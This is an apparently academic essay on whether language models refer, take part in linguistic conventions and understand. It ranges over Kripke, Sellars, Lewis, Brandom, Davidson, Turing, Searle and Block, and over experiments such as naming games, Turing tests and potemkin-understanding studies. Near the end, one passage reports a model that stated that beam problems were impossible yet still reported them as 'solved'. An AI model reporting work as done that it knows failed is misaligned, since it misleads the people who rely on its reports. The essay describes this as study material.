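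A model may also inherit ways of introducing new names, in addition to existing names. When a model writes a program, it often defines a function, names it something like "find_overdue_bills" and uses that name later. Under the rules of the programming language, the name refers to that function, whatever the model intends, if anything. English has looser practices of the same kind, such as drawing something and writing "call this part the crest". If following such a practice is enough to introduce a name, a model could introduce names using what it learned from human text. A critic would reply that the practice works for people only because they intend to name something, which returns to the disagreement between Kripke and Pepp.

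Lederman and Mahowald take the problem as some evidence that models do have intentions. They appeal to interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Someone who assumes that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" as another name for Robespierre can predict how it will answer further questions about Starlight, while working out those answers from its weights would be infeasible. By contrast, we can predict an apple's fall better from gravity than by attributing to the apple a desire to reach the ground.

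On this theory, the third step of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument would probably be false. They would answer that an intention has to be the right kind of inner cause, however well the behaviour fits. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp takes a middle position, on which introducing a name may require only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, and a model might achieve this by processing its input and what it has already written.

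### Referring with a word one barely understands

If the externalists are right and a model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano, the model has something that Luke already had after reading one false sentence. Luke knew nothing substantial about Peano and couldn't have told him apart from Gödel. Externalism can explain how Luke's word refers because it doesn't require such knowledge.

Lederman and Mahowald accept this consequence. They are open to the idea that models don't understand language, and deny only that producing meaningful text requires understanding, since photocopiers produce such text too. If models turn out to have Kripke's intention, that wouldn't show that they understand language either. A person can intend to use "beech" as foresters do and still know only that a beech is some kind of tree. If this person says that the beech by the gate is dying, the statement is about a beech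 and may well be true, even though the person doesn't know enough to tell a beech from other trees.

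## The difference between following a convention and taking part in it

Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm still takes part in the English convention for "beech". They use the word because they expect other people to understand it, and if they call a tree a beech and a forester tells them it is an elm, they will admit they were wrong. A language model uses "beech" much as people do. Whether it takes part in the convention depends on why it uses the word that way and, some philosophers think, on whether anyone can hold it accountable for what it says.

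### Rules that only the trainer has in mind

Suppose there is a rule that traffic keeps to the left. A leaf that blows along the left-hand gutter conforms to the rule by accident. A tourist who has read about the rule and keeps left because of it obeys the rule. A horse may fall between these two cases. If its riders have always rewarded it for keeping left and pulled it back when it strayed, the rule helps to explain why it keeps left, although only the riders have the rule in mind.

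Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls behaviour like the horse's "pattern-governed". The pattern appears because something has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and weakened the tendency to behave otherwise, and the learner needn't intend it. Natural selection can do this, as it did with bees' signals, and so can a trainer. A child's first words must arise in a similar way, because a child who could learn to speak only by obeying rules would already need a language to understand the rules.

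On this account, parents start from a rule about how things ought to be, for example that a child ought to say "red" when looking at red things. The child can't follow that rule yet, but the parents can act on it, such as by praising some answers and correcting others. When the child later sees a fire engine and says "This is red", the remark isn't a deliberate action, but it can still be correct or incorrect. Sellars compares it to sorrow for someone who is bereaved, which is fitting even though nobody decides to feel it.

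Post-training resembles this closely. Developers reward the kinds of answers they think an assistant ought to give, and the model need not have any rule in mind. Pretraining is more like what happened to the bees, since nobody decides which patterns in the text the model ought to pick up. Sellars thought a language needs patterns that lead from perception to words, from one sentence to another, and from words to action. A text-only model has little besides the sentence-to-sentence patterns, while a model that reads pictures and runs programs has some of all three.

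Sellars held that children become full members of the linguistic community when they can train and criticise other speakers and themselves. Chatbots already do similar things, such as pointing out that a user has written "infer" for "imply" and revising their own drafts. A sceptic may answer that this is only more pattern-governed behaviour, because developers trained them to criticise. But Sellars thought that people learn to talk about language through the same kind of training that taught them to talk about tables, so being trained to criticise can't disqualify chatbots unless it disqualifies us too.

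### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis wanted to know what it is for a population to use one language rather than another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains, he treated a language as a function that pairs each sentence with a meaning. English pairs "It is raining" with rain, and countless other possible languages pair it with something else. On his account, a population uses English if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in English. People are truthful if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in English, and trusting if they believe what other people's sentences mean in English. If Ana says "It is raining" only when she thinks it is, and Ben believes her and takes an umbrella, both are doing their part. Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis's 1969 book required only truthfulness,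 and that he added trust later.

Pretraining doesn't make a model truthful in this sense, since it teaches the model to continue false texts as well as true ones. Any convention of truthfulness has to come mainly from post-training.

The table applies Lewis's six conditions, in the version for languages, to a chatbot that has had this training.

| Condition | How a chatbot fares |
|---|---|
| It is truthful and trusting in English | Mostly, if the internal states that guide its answers are beliefs. It usually answers accurately and plans around what users tell it |
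| It believes that other speakers are too | It can predict that people who hear "It is raining" will take umbrellas, which may or may not amount to a belief about them |
| This belief gives it a reason to be truthful and trusting | Unclear. Training explains why it conforms, whether or not it has a reason |
| It prefers that everyone conform | It will write that it does if someone asks, but this is weak evidence |
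| Another language could have served as well | Yes. French would have done, whatever the chatbot is like |
| Speakers know all of this, and know that the others know it | It can explain that words are conventional, but Lewis asks for more than that |

Some apparent failures don't matter much. A chatbot that gives a false answer may still be truthful, because Lewis asked only that speakers *try* never to utter untrue sentences (quoted in *Lewis on languages and language*, 2009), though we would then need to know whether a model tries. A chatbot will refuse to believe a user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but people don't believe everything they are told either. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, gives the example "The number of trees in Canada is odd", which nobody would believe just because someone said it.

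Burge's example of an isolated society suggests that the demand for shared knowledge is too strong even for people. *Language Use Without Conventions* adds the case of French speakers who come to believe that their language is completely innate. If enough speakers believed this, Lewis would have to say they no longer had a convention of using French, though they would go on speaking it as before.

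The condition that speakers conform in order to be understood is harder to set aside, because it is most of what makes someone a party to a convention. There is some evidence that models meet it. When a user announces a new meaning for "drell", a chatbot changes its own usage to match, which it wouldn't do if its habits were fixed. But training could also have produced a habit of adopting the meanings users announce.

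Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that models can't be cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker respects the hearer, which means giving proper weight to the hearer's aims when deciding what to say, and acting accordingly. This respect must be mutual, since accepting it without returning it would be free riding. But we don't owe chatbots such respect, so they can't have any for us. If so, they can't make assertions either, because people who assert something pass on knowledge through cooperation. Others have pointed out that an airport announcement informs passengers equally well when a computer makes it. Almotahari suggests that the computer might then be more like a reliable clock than like someone giving their word.

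If a user mentions a wheelchair while asking about trains to York, a chatbot may well bring up step-free access without being asked. This looks like giving weight to the user's aims. If it is, the argument can also be reversed, and perhaps we owe the chatbot something after all. Almotahari could answer that real respect requires deliberation and that the chatbot doesn't deliberate. That may be true, but it needs a separate defence, which the point about what we owe chatbots can't provide.

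### Conventions among copies of a model

On Lewis's account a convention can grow out of many small encounters, and researchers have tested whether this happens among models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a model play a naming game:

1. A program picks two copies at random. Each sees the same ten letters in a shuffled order and has to choose one as a "name".
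2. If the letters match, both copies gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each copy sees a record of its own last five games, including its partners' choices and its score.
4. The program picks another pair, and the game continues.

The prompt set the goal of maximising one's own points given what the other player did. It didn't mention a population or explain how the program chose partners.

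The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all of them old by now. In groups of 24, all four models came to agree on a single letter, three of them by about the 15th round. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly, and groups also agreed when they had 26 letters to choose from.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, they always settled on A, which single copies already preferred. But a preference could also develop during play. Given only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with no record of earlier games chose M 50.8% of the time, which is no different from chance. They nearly always kept their letter after a success and switched after a failure. But after two failures in a row, they favored M. A copy that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to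 Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage that grew as the copies played one another.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions that a group had already settled on by adding a committed minority of copies that always used the other letter. In a comparable experiment with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to change the group's convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2%, about one copy in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed minority.

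Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that we can't tell these results from what leaked training data would produce. The naming game is well known to researchers, so a model's training data may include descriptions of the game and how it is supposed to end. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that such a model would be expected to move toward a predetermined letter regardless of how the game unfolded. They add that memory alone can't easily explain the biases, which differ from model to model and arise from the interaction.

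The objection may not matter much for Lewis's purposes. People also know from experience that copying a successful choice helps, and conventions they reach with this knowledge are still conventions. A player can know how the game usually ends without knowing which letter to pick.

The game gives good evidence that nearly all the copies came to conform, and that they could have settled on another letter. It also gives some evidence that the copies had expectations, since a copy's choices depended on what its partners had done. But the prompt supplied the preference for matching. It also asked the model to predict a player's next choice, and the program treated the prediction as that player's move. A model could make such predictions without preferring anything. No copy could have known that the whole group shared a convention, because none had been told there was a group.

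Copies of Llama 3.1 drifted away from the weaker letter even though every game in their records had succeeded with it. This is hard to explain if the copies conformed because others did.

Even if the letter met all of Lewis's conditions, it would be a convention only in the way that driving on the left is one. The copies didn't use "M" to tell each other anything, so the game can't test truthfulness or trust. The chat groups in Kim and colleagues' Korean study came closer, because their new names at least described something.

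### Shorter names for the same picture

When two people refer to the same odd shape several times, they soon stop describing it in full. In a 1986 experiment, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had one person describe abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Descriptions shrank from an average of about 41 words in the first round to 8 in the sixth.

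A speaker who says only "the ice skater" is relying on this particular partner to remember what they settled on. The short name is therefore a small convention, and using it is better evidence that the speaker has expectations of the partner than using an ordinary word correctly.

*Talk Less, Interact Better*, a 2024 paper by Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi, tested models that can read pictures on games of this kind. As listeners, some models could follow a partner's convention as the descriptions got shorter. As speakers, the models did little to build a convention. They didn't shorten their own descriptions unless heavily prompted to, and even then only some did.

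In 2025, Hua and Artzi, working with Evan Wang, reported that models became much better at forming such conventions after further training on examples of people doing so. The earlier failure was not a fixed limit of language models. It isn't surprising that the models kept describing everything in full, since chatbots learn to write from documents addressed to strangers and raters often like thorough answers.

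The training also makes success harder to interpret. A model might shorten a description because it expects its partner to remember the longer one, or because descriptions in its training data got shorter with each round. Replacing the partner halfway through, while keeping the same pictures, could help distinguish these explanations. The model should return to the long description if it was relying on what the first partner knew, but not if it was shortening out of habit.

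### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Lewis's conditions concern what people expect and prefer. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars's work, starts instead from what people can hold each other to. On his account, asserting something commits the speaker to that claim and to whatever follows from it. If Ana says that the 9.15 to York hasn't left yet, she is also committed to the claim that Ben can still catch it. Ben may ask what entitles her to say so, and she can point to the display. If she then says that she watched the train leave, he can insist that she give up one of the claims. Brandom calls this tracking of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping", and he thinks that understanding a claim consists in being able to do it.

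The display isn't committed to anything. If it is wrong, passengers complain to the railway. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a chatbot is in much the same position. Only people decide whether its output is correct and are accountable for the results, and the output has no standing until people use it. This is still true of more capable models, though easier to forget. On this view, the conventions in the naming game aren't norms for the models either, because they become norms only if people at some point treat them as such.

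Fenoglio calls the test "positional" because having commitments means occupying a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. No behaviour could therefore prove that a model has commitments. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give a machine such a place, but concludes that today's models can't understand, because understanding consists in taking part in the practice and they are outside it.

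This is mostly right about who is accountable now. If an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund, the passenger will claim it from the airline. But a speaker can lack a recognised position and still understand what is said. Roman slaves couldn't bind themselves by contract under civil law, and their owners were liable for much of what they did, yet they obviously understood Latin. Fenoglio could reply that slaves held each other to their word in daily life, regardless of the law. That seems true, but it makes standing depend on how people treat one another in practice, which makes behaviour relevant again.

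The claim that only people decide what is correct also needs more support. Suppose a user writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and a chatbot replies that it was Gödel. The user checks and accepts the correction. Fenoglio would say that the correction counts because the user accepted it. But a colleague's correction also has no effect if everyone ignores it, so this doesn't yet distinguish the chatbot from the colleague.

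### Plus and quus

Fenoglio also relies on an argument about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein and published in 1982. Suppose Ben has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that this is a mistake, because by "plus" he has always meant *quus*, which Kripke defined like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
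x quus y = 5, otherwise

If Ben meant quus, he should answer 5. Every sum he has ever done fits both addition and quus, so his past answers can't show which he meant. He might say that he learned a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" he meant something that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

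Ben can't satisfy the sceptic by pointing out that he is disposed to answer 125, because the sceptic wanted to know what he *ought* to answer, and a disposition only explains what he will answer. He is also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and we don't conclude that he meant a strange function that includes his mistakes.

All of this applies to a language model. Its training text contained a finite number of sums, which fit both plus and endless variants of quus. Researchers can inspect its weights in far more detail than anyone can inspect Ben's brain, but the weights determine the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Kripke similarly argued that we can't say a calculating machine has malfunctioned unless we know what its designer meant it to compute.

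So the argument doesn't distinguish models from people if we consider each alone. Kripke's own solution was to appeal to the community. We say that a child means addition by "plus" once the child's answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct the child when they don't. A current chatbot meets that standard for ordinary sums at least as well as most adults, and people correct it too. Fenoglio can add that only members of the community count and that a chatbot isn't a member, but the quus example doesn't support this further claim about membership.

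### Using a language without answering for it

A person can use a language, in a fairly thin sense, without knowing what the words mean. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of someone who utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it. The speaker might still know that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and that another verb could replace the second. J. L. Austin called this a phatic act, which means uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. The sentence means that the dog barks, so the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. If dust settled on a table in the shape of the same letters, grammar would have played no part, and in Green's view the shapes would not be words.

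Austin distinguished two acts more demanding than the phatic act. Someone who utters a sentence knowing what it means performs a locutionary act. Someone who also commits to its truth performs an illocutionary act, such as claiming or reporting. An actor on a stage makes no such commitment. Green argues only that models perform phatic acts. They are clearly sensitive to grammar, so their outputs are real words with their usual meanings, including words like "if" and "every" as well as names. A model's lack of communicative intentions therefore doesn't show that its words mean nothing.

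This conclusion is modest and fairly secure, at least for anyone who doesn't already think that every use of a word needs an intention behind it. But it falls well short of showing that the speaker takes part in the convention in Lewis's or Brandom's sense. The person reciting Swahili isn't being truthful in Swahili, and it would be unfair to ask them why they think a dog is barking.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks there is no single answer to whether models really speak, because each theory of meaning sets its own requirements for speaking. We can still describe what most of the theories agree on. If a user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for and it mentions the Louvre, the user can explain that they meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot then apologises and describes that city's replica of the Eiffel Tower. It has responded to the user, repaired a misunderstanding and accepted a correction.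 Leighton therefore calls models "norm-sensitive", but denies that they are "norm-responsible", because they don't treat their claims as commitments of their own.

Part of the evidence for this is that corrections don't last. A chatbot that has just conceded that Canberra is the capital of Australia may say Sydney again in a new conversation. It may also argue for opposite answers to the same dilemma on two occasions, with no pressure to reconcile them. Leighton argues that stored memories don't help, because a chatbot can retrieve an old statement without standing by it.

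But forgetting is weak evidence that someone never owned a claim. A man with severe amnesia may take back a mistake today and repeat it tomorrow, but he still took it back. Stronger evidence would be a model failing to reconcile two of its own statements when both were in its context. Leighton also says that the gap is conceptual and that better training won't overcome it, but limits the analysis to current systems and training. These two claims are hard to fit together.

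Brandom's theory can also count in a model's favour. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, adopt it because it explains a sentence's meaning by the inferences the sentence takes part in, without first requiring mental states or a picture of the world. They propose that truth, for a model, rests on a consensus that people's ratings help to establish during training. They reject theories that explain meaning by truth conditions, partly because these would make a model's language meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. That won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think a model's language is meaningless. A consensus theory also has trouble if all the raters think that Sydney is Australia's capital.

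Arai and Tsugawa and Fenoglio can use Brandom for opposite purposes because they emphasise different parts of his theory. Models are good at following what a claim implies and what it rules out. But for Brandom, the implications that matter are those that speakers are obliged or entitled to accept, and this depends on people holding one another to them. In post-training, raters hold the model to these implications, which puts it in the position of Sellars's trainee.

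### When the conventional meaning is the wrong one

Donald Davidson doubted that speakers need to share conventions. His essay "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986) takes its title from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who keeps using the wrong word. She means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and people have no trouble understanding her.

Davidson explained this with two kinds of theory, or ways of interpreting a speaker. A hearer's *prior* theory is how they are prepared to interpret the speaker before the conversation starts, and it may well include the usual meaning of "derangement". Their *passing* theory is how they interpret the words when they hear them, and in it "derangement" means arrangement. Communication succeeds if the hearer's passing theory is the one the speaker wanted them to use. The two needn't start with the same prior theory, and neither learns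 the passing theory in advance.

If this is right, shared conventions are neither sufficient nor necessary for communication. A hearer who knew only the conventional meanings would misunderstand Mrs Malaprop, and two people could in principle understand each other even if they used words differently. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a shared structure that speakers learn and then apply. Lewis's account would then be fundamentally wrong, not just too simple.

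Gauker (2025) thinks Davidson wrongly assumed that languages are not essentially shared, and so never explained basic communication. The Mrs Malaprop example gives this some support. Her hearers can guess what she means because "derangement" sounds like "arrangement", a word whose conventional meaning they know, and because the rest of her English is mostly normal. A speaker who got every word wrong would be very hard to follow. So it seems that people can understand a particular word without relying on a convention for it, but would rarely understand each other without sharing many conventions.

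On Davidson's argument, following established usage is weaker evidence of understanding, since someone could know all the established meanings and still fail to understand a speaker. Taking up new usage matters more, especially when nobody has announced the new meaning. In the experiments on redefinition, the model usually received an instruction giving the word's new meaning. Mrs Malaprop gives no such instruction, because she doesn't know her usage is unusual.

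Her own line is too famous to make a good test, but new ones are easy to invent. Suppose a user writes, "I've sent the council two formal compliments about the noise and they still haven't done anything. Can you help me write a third?" A chatbot that keeps to the convention for "compliment" will write a letter thanking the council for the noise, but one that understands will draft a complaint.

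## Tests for understanding

A chatbot that reads "formal compliments" as complaints and drafts the right letter has passed a small test of understanding. But people mean different things by "understanding", and a test that is good for one meaning may be useless for another. The table lists four things a test might target, using the example word "drell", which means to write a letter and then not send it.

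| Target | What it would involve for "drell" | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use | Writing "She drelled three letters" where it fits | Ask for sentences |
| Explanation and inference | Saying what the word means, and concluding that the landlord got no letters | Ask questions that the definition doesn't answer directly |
| An internal model | States inside the system that keep track of whether the letter has gone, and that guide its answers | Read those states, then change them |
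| Conscious grasp | An experience of understanding the word, like a person's | No agreed method |

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes a broader distinction between functional understanding, which is roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, and human-like understanding, which also involves a body and experience. Lin thinks current models have a substantial amount of functional understanding in some areas, but no human-like understanding.

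### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

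Turing thought that a conversation could test understanding. In one example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing pointed out that examiners use such questions to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

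In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people to play Turing's game. In each game, the interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. The table shows the results of 1,023 games. "Persona" means that the prompt told the model what kind of person to imitate, and ELIZA is a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

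| System | Interrogator took it for the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

The first four systems all met Turing's 70% standard. Jones and Bergen set a higher one, that interrogators should do no better than chance, and only the two systems with a persona met it in both groups of participants. A smaller test in Finland had a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that 17 of the 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

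The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, usually replied in fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much. GPT-4.5 did better with this prompt, which told it to show less of what it could do. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some people took ELIZA for a human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

Jones and Bergen point out that a model can't win just by seeming plausible, since it has to seem more human than a real person. They conclude that the game tests how humanlike a system is and doesn't test intelligence directly. It tests understanding even less directly, since a chatbot that answered every question about the sonnet perfectly would still lose if it then mentioned that it was a chatbot.

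### The Chinese Room

A stricter interrogator could ask better questions. Two famous arguments hold that even perfect answers wouldn't be enough.

The American philosopher John Searle gave one of them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. Searle knew no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and the rule book tells him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. But Searle has no idea what the questions or answers are about. His argument goes roughly like this:

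1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran that program would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room is running the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later argued more generally that programs handle symbols by their form, minds have thoughts with content, and form alone can't produce content. Bender and Koller use an octopus to make a similar point about learning from text, but the octopus's replies eventually reveal that it doesn't understand, whereas those of the man in the room never do.

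The systems reply is an objection to the first premise. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, just as a processor is only one part of a computer. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

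Searle's answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, which isn't obvious. The man can't say in English what he has just written about, but if someone asks him in Chinese, he produces a good explanation that he can't read. One could describe this as two sets of abilities in one head, with only one of them available to the man. Searle thought it was absurd to credit the second set with understanding, but his example doesn't show whether it has any.

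The robot reply is that the program's symbols would be connected to the things they stand for if it ran inside a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also thought the robot would make no difference. The man could sit inside its head and not know that some of the symbols he received came from a camera, or that some of those he passed out moved the arms.

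The first part of Searle's answer is fair against anyone who claimed that a program alone was enough. In the second part, Searle again looks for understanding in the man, so it won't convince people who accept the systems reply. Harnad agrees with Searle that symbols alone aren't enough but thinks that links to the senses and movement can help ground them.

To run a language model by hand, the man in Searle's Chinese room would multiply and add numbers instead of following a book of rules about Chinese characters. If the model had 100 billion weights, each new token would take about 200 billion steps of arithmetic. At one step a second, he would need more than 6,000 years to write a single token. This makes his experience seem a poor guide to what the whole calculation can do, since he would not notice whether the model was discussing horses or the weather. Searle could still say that the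 length of the calculation changes nothing, because the man would be doing arithmetic however long it took.

Searle designed his room so that no conversation could distinguish it from a Chinese speaker. Examining the program wouldn't help either, because the man could carry out the steps of any program by hand. So if Searle is right, no test of a program's behaviour or organisation could show that running it is enough for understanding.

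### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 argument leaves more room for tests. Block imagined a machine whose programmers had written, in advance, a sensible reply for every conversation that could take place within an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. It would do very well in Turing's game, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'.

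Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself. His machine lacks intelligence because it only looks things up, but he left open whether other programs could be intelligent. We can therefore ask whether language models also only look things up.

They can't, because the table would be far too big. Suppose the user sends only four messages of 20 words each, and has just five sensible choices for each word. The number of different series of messages is

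5⁸⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁵⁵

and the table needs a reply for every one of them. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, while the largest language models have perhaps a few trillion weights, or a few times 10¹². Millière and Buckner add that researchers have found limits to how much models can memorise, and have shown that they write text that appears nowhere in their training data.

Block only needed his machine to be conceivable, so its impossible size doesn't refute his argument that behaviour alone can't guarantee understanding. But a real machine can't store a reply for every possible conversation, which is the most obvious way to converse well without understanding, so it has to produce most of its replies in some other way.

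A sceptic can therefore make a weaker claim, that models blend memorised examples and succeed only when a new case is close enough to an old one. Millière and Buckner think this view gets some support from evidence that models fail after small changes to a task. It may be true for some tasks and not others. The only way to find out is to test models on cases that differ from the training text in ways that matter.

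### Models that define a concept but misapply it

A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same is true of models. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Their reasoning starts from how exams work for people. Call a way of interpreting a concept *f*, which labels each possible example or definition as right or wrong, and call the correct interpretation *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for instance, will give a wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every common human misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues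 call such a set of questions a keystone, *S*:

if *f* is a human interpretation and *f* = *f\** for everything in *S*, then *f* = *f\** everywhere

A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do. It could then correctly answer every question in a set that would show understanding in a person, and still have the concept wrong. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding.

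"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It used definitions as keystones, meaning questions whose correct answers are taken to show that a person understands the concept. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, which it acknowledged when asked.

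| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 |
| Writing examples | 0.40 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 |

The first figure is twice the models' error rate, so they were wrong about 28% of the time, not 55%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate to make 1 stand for guessing, which would get half of those questions right. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling as inflating the numbers. The post also halves the other two rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the first.

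The post makes two better objections. The first is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a good definition doesn't prove understanding even in a person. The second is that nobody gave the same questions to people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't show how many mistakes people would make overall.

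Another difficulty is that, on the formal definition, a single wrong answer shows that a model has the wrong interpretation. People who know what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables, and we don't conclude that they have a different concept, just as we don't conclude from Ben's mistakes in long sums that he means something other than addition.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in under 2%. So at least this part of the problem varied greatly between models.

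Even if people do make such mistakes, definitions are an especially poor test for language models. A person usually learns to define a word after using it for some time, whereas a model's training text may contain thousands of definitions of "haiku". In Kim and colleagues' Korean experiment, by contrast, models could often put new words in the right place but couldn't define them exactly.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the same problem with tests of whether someone can track other people's beliefs. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 answered such questions correctly. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognise that she could see the popcorn. Later work fixed many of these errors by spelling out what a transparent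 bag lets people see. The model may have been able to represent beliefs and failed because it knew too little about transparent bags.

### Similar gaps in 2026

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to newer models and to puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The usual test asks for one new output grid. Beger and colleagues also asked models to write the rule as a program, judge whether other pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

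On 400 well-known puzzles, the five models got 63–89% right on the usual test but passed all five other tasks on only 21–58%. Part of this drop is expected, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all of them only 59% of the time. Most of the models also used little of their reasoning capacity. Still, the extra tasks changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 was 24 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the usual test but did about as well on the five tasks together.

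Beger and colleagues also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Changing the task added about five percentage points, which suggests that many of the failures came from ordinary unreliability rather than trouble with one particular use of a rule.

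Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. But we should expect a low figure, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The models also did each task in a new conversation, so they had to work out the rule again without seeing any earlier program.

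*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes what models do when the load in a problem is more than the beam can carry. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 rejected 5 of 20 such problems and accepted the other 15. In 13 of those 15, it stated that the situation was impossible but still reported the problem as "solved". A related study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), found that newer models rejected more of the impossible problems than older ones.

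Opus 5 noticed that the beam would fail in those 13 cases, so it applied the concept correctly, but it didn't act on what it noticed. That would be a serious fault in an engineer, but we wouldn't usually say the engineer didn't know what "collapse" means.

Other models show a similar gap between recognising something and using it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this knowledge. A recognition question might ask whether Ana knows that the milk is sour, and an application question might ask whether she will pour it. The gap was much smaller on a second set of questions, and a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognising on a third. Changes such as asking for step-by-step reasoning partly closed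 the gap, so the models probably already had some of the ability they had failed to show.

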